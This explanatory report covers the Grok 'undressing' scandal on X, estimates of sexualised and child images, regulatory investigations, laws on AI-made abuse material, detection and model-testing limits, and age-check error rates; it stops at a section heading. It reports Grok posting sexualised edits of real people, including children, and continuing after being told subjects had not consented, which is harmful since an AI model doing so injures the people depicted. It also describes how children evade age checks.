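Grok is both a separate app and an account on X. Anyone could tag the account beneath a photograph and ask for a change, and Grok posted the altered picture in the same public thread. In late December 2025 X made this kind of editing easier, and large numbers of users began asking Grok to put women in bikinis or underwear. Others made similar requests about children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes pictures of children undressed, in sexualised positions or being physically harmed.

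Nudification apps had existed for years, but users had to find one and then share the result themselves. On X, users could find a photograph, alter it with Grok and share the result with an audience without leaving the platform.

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X over 11 days from 29 December. Software picked out the sexualised images, and people checked those that seemed to show children. From this sample, the group estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children. The New York Times, using a different method and nine days of posts, estimated that at least 1.8 million images sexualised women.

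The estimate for children is 0.5% of 4.6 million, or about 23,000, but it is based on only about 100 pictures in the sample. Chance alone could easily move that count by 20 in either direction, so the true number could be anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000, even if the reviewers judged every picture correctly.

The group's definition of "sexualised" matters more than the sampling error because it includes people in swimwear or underwear. Some of the 23,000 images may therefore not legally be CSAM, so the estimate does not support Vergnolle's statement that Grok generated at least 23,000 CSAM images. But if even a tenth of them were, Grok would have generated more than 2,000 CSAM images in 11 days on a mainstream platform. The group also did not examine the original photographs or the requests, so it could not tell how many of the people shown had consented.

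Most people making these requests were probably not committed offenders. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images online and gets them removed, monitors forums where offenders meet. Users there mostly avoided Grok because they thought a large public platform could identify them, according to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026).

X had not prepared for misuse on this scale. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle found that none of the three reports X had published mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of CSAM on X as a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the service had tens of millions of users.

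### What X changed

On 9 January 2026 X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from the Grok account. This probably reduced the number of pictures and made users easier to trace, but anyone willing to pay could still use Grok to undress a stranger in a photograph. Five days later, X said it would stop the account from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing, for all users. It also promised to block such images in countries where they were illegal.

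After X announced these changes, Reuters reporters tested Grok with photographs of themselves and their colleagues, often telling it that the person had not agreed. In the first round, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests. The reporters were all adults, so the tests are not direct evidence about pictures of children, but they show that the changes had not stopped Grok from producing sexualised images of people after being told they had not agreed.

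### The investigations

Ofcom, the British regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it could not investigate illegal images made in the separate Grok app, because the Online Safety Act excludes much of what a chatbot creates in a private conversation. That month it also announced that its researchers would test X and Grok using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*.

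Ofcom narrowed the case in an update of 14 October 2026 to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). It said it would concentrate on illegal content, including CSAM and intimate images shared without consent, and set aside the question of whether X had protected children from pornography. Ofcom staff had found that accounts without a completed age check could still open age-restricted pornography in certain circumstances. X fixed the fault when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom said the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok and made no finding on whether X had broken the law.

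Ofcom's focus on illegal content makes sense, since that was the main complaint about Grok. But its investigation of X was still open at the start of December, almost eleven months after it began. Ofcom has promised another update before the end of the year. If it decides against X, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January and had not decided it by 3 December. One issue is whether Grok counts as part of X for the risk reports. Vergnolle argues that it does, and that the Commission should stop platforms from leaving integrated services out of their assessments. She also asks what the Commission can do about content that is less clearly illegal if it cannot enforce the law against CSAM.

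Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, began investigating X and xAI on 3 February. It is examining whether they used personal data lawfully and built in suitable safeguards. California's attorney general also opened an inquiry. Plaintiffs in the United States allege that xAI trained Grok on CSAM and left out standard safeguards.

### What the Internet Watch Foundation has found

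Many offenders use image models that, unlike Grok, run on their own computers, where no company can refuse a request or keep a record of it. They also share small files that adapt these models for particular purposes. On one forum in December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 such files, including some that reproduced the likeness of known abuse victims or child celebrities.

In 2025 the IWF assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as realistic CSAM. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before, and 65% of the videos fell into the most severe category in British law. In the first half of 2026, the latest period with figures, the charity found 6,310 AI-made images, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* reports that girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender. The IWF's *IWF urges EU action as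 more AI child sexual abuse images found* adds that some of the images showed children under two.

These figures count only what Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) analysts found and assessed. The IWF actively searches for material, and a single forum can contain thousands of pictures, so the totals partly depend on where its staff look. That could explain some of the 40% rise in images, but hardly the increase in videos from 13 to 3,443. The IWF says AI-made material was still a relatively small share of all the illegal content it dealt with in 2025.

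Children in Britain can report sexual images of themselves through the Report Remove service. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports involving images that children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. According to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, the images include some altered with ordinary editing software, so AI did not necessarily produce them all.

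Between 1 June and 7 August 2025, IWF analysts also confirmed 17 reports of AI-made CSAM images on one website where users chatted with characters. The site looked like a legal service for adults, but a hidden section offered characters who would act out the sexual abuse of children. Pictures appeared when a user chose a character, and users could ask for more. Both the site's owners and its users had created characters, and the site charged a subscription after a short free trial, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Disturbing’ AI-generated child sexual abuse images found on hidden chatbot website* (2025).

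Of the images, 94% were in the least severe legal category, and 82% of the reports showed children aged 11 to 13. Analysts were convinced by the text instructions stored with the images that whoever made them had meant to produce CSAM. All 17 reports came from one site, so they cannot show how common such services are. They also exclude the conversations, because the IWF's remit covers only visual material.

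### Four legal questions

Whether a service like this breaks the law depends on the country. The table compares federal law in the United States and Australia, British law, and the new ban in the EU's AI Act.

| Question | United States | United Kingdom | Australia | EU ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a real child be involved? | Not if the image is obscene | No | No | No |
| Do drawings count? | Only if obscene | Yes, under a separate offence | Yes | Only realistic images |
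| Does text count? | Only under general obscenity law | Mostly only under general obscenity law | Yes | No |
| Is the toolmaker liable? | No specific offence | If the tool is made or adapted for the purpose | If the maker intends that use | If the product lacks adequate safeguards |

### The United States: abuse images and obscenity

American law treats sexual images of real children differently from those of invented children. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect sexual images of real children, because producing them involves abusing a child. In 1996 Congress extended the ban on such images to those that only appeared to show a minor, but the Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The 1982 reasoning did not apply to images made entirely by computer, because they recorded no crime and had no victim.

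The government had argued that such pictures might encourage abusers or help them groom children, but the Court considered the link to abuse too indirect to justify banning speech. The majority also rejected the government's concern that defendants would escape conviction by claiming that genuine photographs were computer-made. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but wrote that he might think differently if technology made this defence work.

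AI has made that fear more realistic. IWF analysts say that often they can tell an image is AI-made only because they know the victim and know that the scene never happened. Some models have also learned from photographs of real abuse, which makes it harder to argue that a synthetic image has no victim. But an image of an invented child, made by a model trained only on lawful pictures, is still close to what the Court protected in 2002.

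*Ashcroft* did not decide the legal status of pictures altered to show an identifiable child. Federal law treats these as child pornography if they are sexually explicit, which would cover the worst of Grok's edits. Many pictures of children in bikinis would probably not be explicit enough.

Prosecutors mainly use an obscenity statute that Congress passed in 2003 to charge people over sexual images of invented children. It covers drawings, cartoons and computer-made images, and expressly does not require the child to be real. Prosecutors usually have to persuade a jury that the picture is obscene. An obscene picture appeals to a "prurient" interest in sex by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. This test is harder to meet than the one for images of real children, but explicit pictures of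 child abuse will often meet it.

*United States v. Anderegg* tests how far the statute reaches. In 2024 federal prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Steven Anderegg with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors. They said he had made the images with Stable Diffusion, a freely available image model, and accused him of sending some to a 15-year-old boy. In February 2025 Judge James Peterson dismissed the possession charge. He relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that the government cannot punish people merely for having obscene material at home. That protection does not cover images of real children, but Anderegg's images were AI-generated.

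Peterson let the other charges stand. The government appealed to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana. It is unclear whether that court has ruled.

Even if the ruling survives, it may protect few users of companion apps. *Stanley* covers keeping obscene material at home, not making or receiving it. Someone who asks a companion for a picture receives it over the internet from a company's server, and a prosecutor could argue that the user helped to produce it. The ruling matters more to someone who runs a model on their own computer, though that person may still face a production charge.

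The 2003 statute covers only visual depictions. Writing without pictures can be obscene under older laws, but prosecutors have rarely brought such cases. According to the IWF, no federal offence is aimed specifically at people who build CSAM generators. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images, including AI-made ones, of identifiable people without their consent, but it does not ban the tools used to make them.

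### The United Kingdom: a crime of making the tool

Under British law, an image of child abuse is illegal "regardless of whether it depicts a real child or not", as Helen Rance of the National Crime Agency told the IWF. A lifelike AI image of this kind counts as an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" under a 1978 law. Cartoons and drawings may be "prohibited images" under a 2009 law, which carries a lower maximum sentence.

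The law treats text differently from images. Publishing an obscene story about children can be a crime, but there is no general offence of possessing one. Britain does ban possessing manuals that give advice on abusing children. A chatbot's reply could conceivably fall under that ban if it gave practical guidance, but most role-play would not.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, goes further by creating an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a tool for generating child abuse images. The offence applies to companies as well as individuals, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026), and the maximum sentence is five years. It is unclear whether the government has brought the offence into force. The Act also makes companies responsible for crimes that senior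 managers commit within their authority, as Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains.

The offence covers a "thing" that someone has made or adapted for creating abuse images. The 202 files on the forum fit that description well, but Grok does not, because xAI built it as a general-purpose product, and users' ability to misuse it does not show that anyone made it to create abuse images. A companion app would be a harder case if its developer had fine-tuned a general image model on childlike characters in sexual poses.

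Clyde & Co also describe a new crime of offering chatbots that generate prohibited content. Osborne Clarke's more detailed summary lists no such offence, but describes a power for ministers to extend the Online Safety Act to AI services. That power would let them regulate chatbots without making each failure a crime.

### Australia: written role-play can be a crime

Australia's federal criminal code defines child abuse material to include text that describes someone who is, or is implied to be, under 18 in a sexual pose or activity, if reasonable people would find it offensive. The definition also covers representations of people, including drawings. In 2008 a judge in New South Wales upheld a conviction over sexual cartoons of child characters from *The Simpsons*.

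An adult who writes a sexual scene about a 14-year-old character with a companion chatbot may therefore be committing a crime in Australia, even if nobody else reads it. In America the same conversation would probably be lawful. Under Australian law the developer may also be liable if it created or runs the service with the intention that people use it for child abuse material, but careless design would not meet that requirement.

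The case for covering text as well as images is that users can rehearse abuse in detail through role-play, with a chatbot that responds to what they want. The IWF worries that such chatbots normalise sexual interest in children and give offenders an outlet for it. But most of its evidence of harm concerns images, some of which involve real victims. A written scene about an invented child has no real victim, and it is unclear how often such role-play leads anyone to abuse a child.

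A ban on text could also cover serious fiction, survivors' accounts and teenagers' stories about characters their own age. The Australian code partly addresses this by requiring courts to consider literary, artistic and educational merit when deciding whether material is offensive. This helps a novelist more than a chatbot user whose unedited chat has little literary merit.

### The EU ban: a rule about products

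Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate material of identifiable people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban covers selling, supplying and using such systems. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

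Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that companies may not put an AI system on the EU market unless it has adequate safeguards against creating this material, such as abuse detection. Under the British offence, a prosecutor has to show that someone made or adapted a tool for producing abuse images, whereas an EU regulator can ask whether the safeguards were good enough. The EU rule therefore suits a general product like Grok better. The meaning of "adequate" is still unsettled, and the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

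The ban takes its definition of CSAM from a 2011 directive on child abuse. That definition covers only visual material, including realistic images of children who do not exist. A companion that writes sexual role-play about a child therefore falls outside this ban unless it also sends a realistic picture of the scene.

The directive also lets member states exempt certain realistic images that a person makes and keeps purely for private use, provided that no images of real children were used to make them and there is no risk that they will spread. This resembles the distinction in *Anderegg*. In March 2026, EU institutions were still negotiating a replacement that would criminalise creating or possessing AI models designed to produce CSAM.

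On 3 December, one day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That is too early to judge the law, and many of these sites operate from outside Europe. But the Commission's unfinished case against X gives some support to Vergnolle's view that enforcing existing rules is more urgent for Europe than adopting new ones.

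### Why detection is harder for AI-made material

Companies have traditionally found CSAM by matching uploaded pictures against known images. After an analyst confirms that a picture is illegal, software converts it into a hash, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. Platforms compare the hash of each uploaded picture with a list of hashes of known images. Some hashing methods can match a picture even after someone has resized or slightly altered it. Platforms do not need to keep copies of the illegal images, and false matches are rare.

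Hash matching cannot find an image that nobody has reported. This was already a weakness, but offenders can now make as many new images of a victim as they like, an analyst says in the Internet Watch Foundation's *Threat of AI-generated content*. The charity adds AI-made images to its hash list once it has assessed them, which helps to stop copies from spreading, but a new image that a companion chatbot generates for one user will not be on the list.

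For new images, companies need classifiers to estimate whether a picture is sexual and whether it shows a child. Either estimate can be wrong, especially for older teenagers and young-looking adults. An invented person has no birth date, so a reviewer can only judge how old they look.

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when illegal images are rare. Suppose 100 of every million pictures on a service are illegal, and a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag 90 illegal pictures and about 1,000 lawful ones, so only about 8% of its alerts will be correct. A company can reasonably block all the flagged pictures, since a user loses little if a companion fails to send one. Reporting all the users involved to the police would be much harder to justify, so people have to review the alerts first.

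Because AI services create the pictures themselves, they can check both the request and the result, which gives them an advantage over social networks. Someone running a model on their own computer can remove these checks, which is one reason Britain made it a crime to possess an image generator built to make sexual abuse images of children.

Text role-play contains no images to check against known abuse images. Almost every conversation is new, so a list of known passages would catch little except copied stories. The remaining option is to use classifiers, which can lose track of a character's age in a long story. They may also flag a survivor describing abuse or a teenager asking for help. Staff who review the alerts have to read intimate conversations, which is a serious intrusion when most alerts are wrong.

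### Why testing a model can be a crime

The obvious way to test whether a model will produce CSAM is to ask it to, but if the safeguards fail, the tester has created an illegal image and may be guilty of making and possessing it. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. British law allows some exceptions, for example for investigating crime, but they were not written for routine safety testing. American federal law has no clear exemption for researchers.

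Even the IWF, which has legal permission to view and keep CSAM, did not test whether the chatbots on the site it investigated could generate more, because this was outside its legal remit. Its analysts could confirm the images already on display but not how easily the system would make new ones.

Developers can gather some evidence without creating illegal images. They can search the training data for known CSAM, check whether the model refuses forbidden requests, and test separately whether it can draw children and whether it can produce adult pornography, since a model could combine the two abilities. If it has both, the developer can remove one or add stronger filters. But these checks do not show how often the filters fail, which a regulator would most want to know.

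In November 2025 the British government proposed a scheme of authorised testers, which it added to the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act. Under the scheme, ministers can authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to test models under set conditions without committing a crime. It also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government said it would bring in experts to advise on keeping the material secure and protecting the people who have to look at it. It is unclear whether ministers have authorised anyone yet.

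The scheme should let testers measure failure rates directly, and developers could fix faults before releasing a model. It permits testing but does not require it, and the IWF wants the law to make testing compulsory before release. Authorisation protects testers only from liability under British law, which is a problem for companies whose engineers and computers are in several countries.

Testing written role-play is legally easier in Britain and America, where creating the text is usually not a crime. Researchers there can check whether a companion will continue a sexual scene after being told that a character is 14. Australia has the broadest law on text, and the transcript itself could be child abuse material there, so outsiders who run such tests take the greatest legal risk.

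## How well age checks work: technical trials and their error rates

Every online age check can mistake a child for an adult (a false accept) or an adult for a child (a false reject). Some methods reveal more about the user than others, which matters a great deal on an app that stores intimate conversations.

### Checks against an existing record

In a document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence. Software checks the document for signs of forgery and reads the date of birth. The user then takes a selfie. A liveness test checks that a real person is in front of the camera, and face recognition compares the selfie with the photo on the document. Most services hire a specialist firm for this. The firm sees the user's name, face and document number, while the service may learn only that the user is an adult. Some firms delete the images within days, and others keep them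 longer.

Checking an identity document should be the most accurate method, because it takes the age from an official record instead of estimating it. It can fail if a child shows an adult's document and the face comparison is weak or missing. It also excludes adults who have no document or refuse to show one.

A bank can confirm that a customer is over 18 without a new photograph. The user chooses their bank, logs in through its app and agrees to the check, and the service receives a yes or no. The bank already holds the date of birth, but it may learn which service asked. In Britain a credit card can also serve as evidence of age because only adults can hold one, but a debit card cannot because many children have them. This was a weakness in Luka's argument that taking card details would help to check the ages of Replika's users.

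British mobile phone companies block adult websites by default and lift the block for customers who show that they are adults. A service can ask the phone company whether the block is off. The answer describes the phone's account, so a child will pass the age check if the parent who pays the bill has lifted the block.

In January 2025, Ofcom listed all of these among the methods that can be "highly effective", the standard in British law. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining facial age estimation* that Ofcom also ruled out self-declaration.

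### Estimates from faces and behaviour

Facial age estimation needs no document. Software finds the face in a photo or video and checks that it belongs to a live person. A model trained on faces of known age then estimates the person's age, for example as 23.4, and the service compares the estimate with a cut-off. The model does not identify the person, so nobody needs to keep the picture. Users usually have to trust the supplier to delete it, unless the estimate runs entirely on their own phone. The method's basic weakness is that people of the same age look different.

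Character.AI and OpenAI use age inference, which estimates a user's age from information the company already holds, which can include the user's conversations. The user does nothing and may not know they are being checked. In a related method, an outside firm looks up where someone has used an email address, since an address linked to a mortgage probably belongs to an adult. Inference works badly for new accounts and for people whose habits are unusual for their age.

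### App stores and digital credentials

Apple and Google can also check ages for every app on a device. A parent enters a child's birth date when setting up a phone, and the app store then gives apps that request it an age range, but not the birth date. But if a child is given a parent's old tablet that is still signed in to the parent's account, every app on it will treat the child as an adult. App stores also can't control what a child opens in a web browser, and Character.AI ran on the web for eight months before it had an app.

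A digital credential lets people prove they are over 18 without revealing who they are. The European Commission has designed an app for this, which each EU country can adapt. To set it up, the user scans a passport and takes a video selfie, and the phone compares the two without sending them to a server, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. Users can also prove their age with an identity card, a banking app or a visit to an office. The phone then stores a credential from a trusted issuer. When a website checks the user's age, the app reveals only whether the user is old enough.

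The EU's age verification app uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A companion service could confirm that a trusted issuer had vouched for a user's age without learning the user's name or birth date. According to the European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint*, two services that compared their records could not tell that the same person had used both. When the Commission declared the app technically ready in April 2026, this technique was ready on Android but not on iPhones, whose users would get a batch of credentials instead.

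Tying an adult's credential to one phone makes it harder to copy, but a child can still borrow the phone when it's unlocked. The app's privacy protections also make some abuse harder to spot. If nobody can link one proof to another, it's hard to notice that 50 children are using the same adult's credential.

The European Commission asked member states to release their versions of the EU age verification app by the end of 2026, according to Mobile ID World's *EU Age Verification App Targets Smartphone Rollout Across Member States*. PPC Land points out that the rollout depends on 27 national administrations, and then on people choosing to install the app. Nobody appears to have published error or misuse rates from everyday use.

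### Why services set the cut-off above 18

Facial age estimates have the best public error figures of any method. Because the estimates are imprecise, services commonly let people through only if they look at least 25, and send everyone else to another check, such as a document check.

Suppose a model's errors are normally distributed around the true age with a standard deviation of 3 years. Someone who has just turned 17 passes a cut-off of 18 if the model overestimates their age by at least 1 year, which happens about 37% of the time. To pass a cut-off of 25, they need an overestimate of at least 8 years, which happens about 0.4% of the time. But the higher cut-off also sends about 84% of 22-year-olds to a second check, because they pass only if the model overestimates their age by at least 3 years.

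The higher cut-off therefore protects children but inconveniences young adults. It would inconvenience fairly few users on a website whose users are mostly middle-aged, but companion apps attract many people in their early twenties.

### What NIST has measured

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been testing software that estimates age from photographs since 2023. Companies submit prototypes voluntarily, and NIST runs them on its own computers, using about 11 million photographs of people whose ages it knows. The photographs come from visa applications in Mexico, American immigration offices, border crossings and police arrests.

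The software has improved over the past decade. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best average error on the same set of visa photographs fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years in the first round of the new test. An August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms, whose average errors ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years for people aged 18 to 24 photographed in immigration offices.

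The number of children who would pass as adults depends on large overestimates of age, which an average error can hide. NIST therefore also counts the children whom each algorithm judged to be at or above a cut-off age. The table shows the lowest, median and highest rates among the 33 algorithms on the immigration office photographs. NIST gave equal weight to both sexes and to six regions of birth.

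| Child's age and cut-off | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 14, cut-off 25 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 24.6% |
| Aged 17, cut-off 25 | 1.9% | 7.8% | 52.2% |
| Aged 14, cut-off 28 | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | 10.3% |
| Aged 17, cut-off 28 | 0.5% | 2.3% | 26.3% |

Even the lowest rate for 17-year-olds at a cut-off of 25 is about five times the 0.4% in the illustration. Yet the illustration's spread of 3 years means an average error of 2.4 years, which is close to what the better algorithms achieve. Part of the difference arises because most 17-year-olds are some months past their birthday, but the main reason is probably that real errors do not follow a bell curve. Some people look much older than they are, and software can misjudge whole groups.

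NIST tested age-estimation algorithms on photographs of the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself almost daily since 2000. Even the steadiest algorithms' estimates had a spread of about two years, though his pose hardly changed. The six algorithms in the first round also overestimated his age by around five years. A 17-year-old whose age was overestimated by the same amount would pass a cut-off of 22 about half the time. Repeating the check would not reliably fix the mistake, because most of the error comes from the face rather than the photograph.

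The choice of supplier can matter as much as the choice of cut-off. The worst algorithm passed more 17-year-olds at a cut-off of 28 than the median one did at 25. A law that requires "facial age estimation" without setting a maximum error rate could therefore allow a product that lets in half of all 17-year-olds.

More recent results show some progress. In NIST's update of 15 May 2026, the German company Dermalog had the lowest false accept rate at a cut-off of 25, at 1.7% plus or minus 1 percentage point. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* doesn't state which ages this rate covers, so it may not be comparable with the 1.9% in the table. NIST last updated its results on 29 July, according to Rijo.

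### Differences by sex and ethnicity

Girls are more likely than boys to pass as adults. With 30 of the 33 algorithms in the 2025 update, girls aged 14 to 17 passed an age cut-off of 25 more often than boys of the same age. With the newest algorithm from Yoti, a British supplier, 5.6% of the girls and 0.8% of the boys passed.

Accuracy also varies with where people were born. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) gives average errors for people aged 14 to 30 from 1.8 years for East European men to 3.3 years for East African women. NIST uses birthplace as a rough stand-in for ethnicity and does not measure skin tone. Hanaoka and colleagues explain that recovering skin tone from photographs is unreliable, and that software probably responds to many other features, such as cheekbones and eyebrows.

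The pattern differs between products. One Dermalog algorithm passed 31% of 17-year-old East European girls at a cut-off of 25 but only 11% of East African girls. For another supplier's algorithm, the rates among 17-year-old boys were 84% for West Africans and 6% for East Europeans. A service could therefore choose a product with a good overall score and still fail to protect a large group of its users. It would need to test the product on people like its own users, and few small companion companies could afford to do this well.

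### What the NIST test leaves out

NIST tests only the age estimate. It does not test whether someone can fool the camera with a disguise or a picture of another person, or how well the second check works. Its subjects also were not posing for an age check.

The software may be more or less accurate on a phone than on these photographs. Algorithms generally did worse on border photographs, which officers take with a webcam, often at an angle or in poor light. Yoti's average error for 18- to 24-year-olds was 4.3 years on border photographs and 3.3 years on photographs from immigration offices. A modern phone has a better camera than a border desk, but someone using a companion app at night may not have better lighting.

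NIST's figures for adults also need adjusting for a companion service, because they assume equal numbers of users at every age from 18 to 71. On that assumption, an algorithm from the supplier Regula, one of the most accurate, would send 12.6% of adults to a second check at a cut-off of 25 and 19% at a cut-off of 28. Ages 18 to 24 make up 13% of the range, so even perfect software would send about 13% of adults to a second check at a cut-off of 25. If half of an app's adult users were under 25, that share would be half.

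### Australia's technology trial

The Australian government commissioned a broader test before its ban on social media accounts for under-16s began in December 2025. The government says the trial assessed more than 60 technologies from 48 suppliers, covering verification, estimation and inference. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (2025) concludes that Australia can carry out age checks "privately, efficiently and effectively", though no one method suits every situation. The Scheme, which ran the trial, is a British company whose business is certifying age-check products, so it had relevant expertise but also an interest in the industry's success.

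The trial's findings on facial estimation are more qualified than its headline conclusion. Its final report describes a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side of an age limit, where errors are more likely, and says that services need a buffer. Systems also did poorly at age 13, which matters for chatbots that admit teenagers but not younger children. About 8.5% of 16-year-olds failed a check that they were at least 16, according to Particle.news' *Australia's Age-Check Report Backs Under-16 Social Media Ban*. Accuracy near the limit was lower for female and non-white users, and the software's training data included too few Indigenous people.

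The report says that "the likelihood of a false decision tends to zero outside a reasonable buffer". Biometric Update took this to mean that a service for over-18s should probably set its cut-off at 21. NIST's results suggest that this is too low. The median algorithm passed 9.3% of children aged 13 to 17 (a weighted average) at a cut-off of 22, and 2.3% at 25. The trial tested complete products and NIST tested old photographs, so their results could reasonably differ. But NIST's sample is large enough to measure rare errors, and the number of children a popular service lets in depends on those errors.

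The Free Speech Union of Australia, a campaign group that opposes the policy the trial supported, says that one system the report recommended would mistake more than 40% of 10-year-olds for people over 16. It also says that the trial produced no evidence about disabled people. The 40% figure concerns only one system, so it does not show that the method fails in general. But NIST also found some very weak products, and a national trial could have helped buyers most by naming such products and setting a minimum standard.

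### How often children get past checks

Laboratory error rates do not include children who lie about their age or borrow an account. The best-known figures on these workarounds come from Internet Matters, a British online-safety organisation that surveyed 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents. Britain's main age-check duties took effect in July 2025, and the organisation published its results in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that 32% of the children said they had bypassed an age check in the previous two months. The most common methods were entering a false birth date (13%) and using someone else's login (9%).

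The AVPA's *Response to Internet Matters report*, from the trade association for age-check suppliers, argues that the figures are less alarming than they look because the most common method was giving a false birth date. That is a fair point, since a form that accepts any date does not check age. But if both percentages are shares of all the children surveyed, as they appear to be, false birth dates and borrowed logins account for at most 22 of the 32 percentage points, so at least one child in ten must have got past a check in some other way. Even a perfect check of an account's owner cannot stop a child from using the account afterwards.

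Some children said they had disguised their faces. PC Gamer quotes a mother whose 12-year-old son did this and got an estimate of 15. That is a serious error for a social network with a minimum age of 13, because it would let him in, but it would not get him past a check for adults.

About 17% of parents said they had helped their child pass an age check, and another 9% had knowingly let their child get past one, according to Particle.news' *UK Kids Are Evading Online Age Checks With Simple Tricks, Report Finds*. Many were probably letting a child use a game or social network, and fewer would knowingly do the same for a sexual companion. The survey didn't separate companions from other services or count the children who tried to get past a check and failed, so its 32% figure is not a failure rate for any method.

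According to Ofcom, use of virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, roughly doubled in Britain after July 2025 and then fell back. It is unclear how many of the new users were children, since adults who did not want to show a passport to a pornography site had as much reason to use a VPN.

Offering several age-check methods helps adults, because someone without a passport can use a bank account instead. But it also lets a child who fails one check try another, so the whole system may be little better than its weakest method.

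### The privacy objections

Age checks require adults to hand over private information, which companies sometimes fail to protect. In October 2025 Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, said attackers had gained access to data held by a customer support supplier. Photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents may have been exposed. Discord had collected many of them from people appealing decisions about their age.

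The attackers reached a support system, not the software that estimates ages, but age estimation can't avoid appeals. In the illustration, a cut-off of 25 sends most 22-year-olds to a second check, and many of them will have to show a document. Raising the cut-off to protect more children therefore also increases the number of documents that could be stolen, unless the second check uses a bank or a digital credential.

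Suppliers also reply that they delete data quickly. The Australian trial found that their data practices were generally robust, but warned that some were building tools to let police, regulators or coroners retrace a person's age checks. Biometric Update reports that those suppliers were keeping more data than they needed because they expected requests from the authorities. John Pane, who chairs the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, resigned from the trial's advisory board in August 2025, partly over how its preliminary report presented the evidence.

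The strongest reply to the objection about leaks is that some age checks don't require users to send the company a document. Estimating age on the user's phone or using an EU-style credential therefore removes most of the risk. The objection then applies mainly to the many services that still use older methods. Banning suppliers from keeping documents after a check would help, but users could not easily confirm that a supplier had complied.

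### What is different about companions

A companion service may hold a year of messages in which a user described their fantasies, their marriage and their worst fears, which can reveal more than a pornography site's record of the videos they watched. If the service also holds the user's verified name, a leak would be more harmful, and the user would find it much harder to deny writing the messages.

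Age checks do not always create this link. A subscriber has usually already given the company a card and an email address, so an identity document adds little to what the company could find out. Someone using a free account under an invented name loses more privacy. These users may include the people most at risk if identified, such as gay men in countries that punish homosexuality.

A companion service can limit the damage by having an outside firm do the check and storing only the result. But the outside firm may then have a record that a named person wanted to use a sexual companion app, which is sensitive information. The EU design avoids this problem too, because the issuer does not learn where the user presents the credential. The sale of Character.AI shows why it matters what a company stores, since any identity records attached to adults' accounts could pass to the buyer along with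 their chats.

Age inference can be intrusive on a companion app, even though nobody has to show a passport. The best evidence of age is in the conversations, and a company that uses them has to analyse people's sexual and emotional lives to decide whether they are adults. Many users might prefer a five-second face scan if they trusted the company to delete it.

Mistakes also last longer on a companion service, where a child who passes a single check may keep the same account and the same romantic chatbot partner for months. Mistakes matter more for younger children, because a 13-year-old could spend years on the service before turning 18, while a 17-year-old will soon be an adult. Facial estimation is most useful for keeping out younger children, since the better algorithms rarely mistake a 14-year-old for a 25-year-old.

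A service that offers sexual role-play could sensibly estimate age from a face scan on the user's phone, with a cut-off of at least 25, and let adults who are estimated to be younger than that use a bank check or digital credential instead. The service would store only the result and check again if a user said they were a child. This would still admit some 17-year-olds and children using an adult's account, and some adults would refuse the check. But it would stop most younger children without creating a list of names that could be linked to the conversations.

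## Australia's codes and what four companion services disclosed

In Australia, a companion service that offers sexual role-play now generally has to check that its users are adults. This duty comes from the Age-Restricted Material Codes, which are binding rules on pornography, self-harm and violent material. Most of the rules took effect on 9 March 2026. A few months earlier, eSafety, the online safety regulator, had questioned four companion companies about their safeguards.

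### Who wrote the codes

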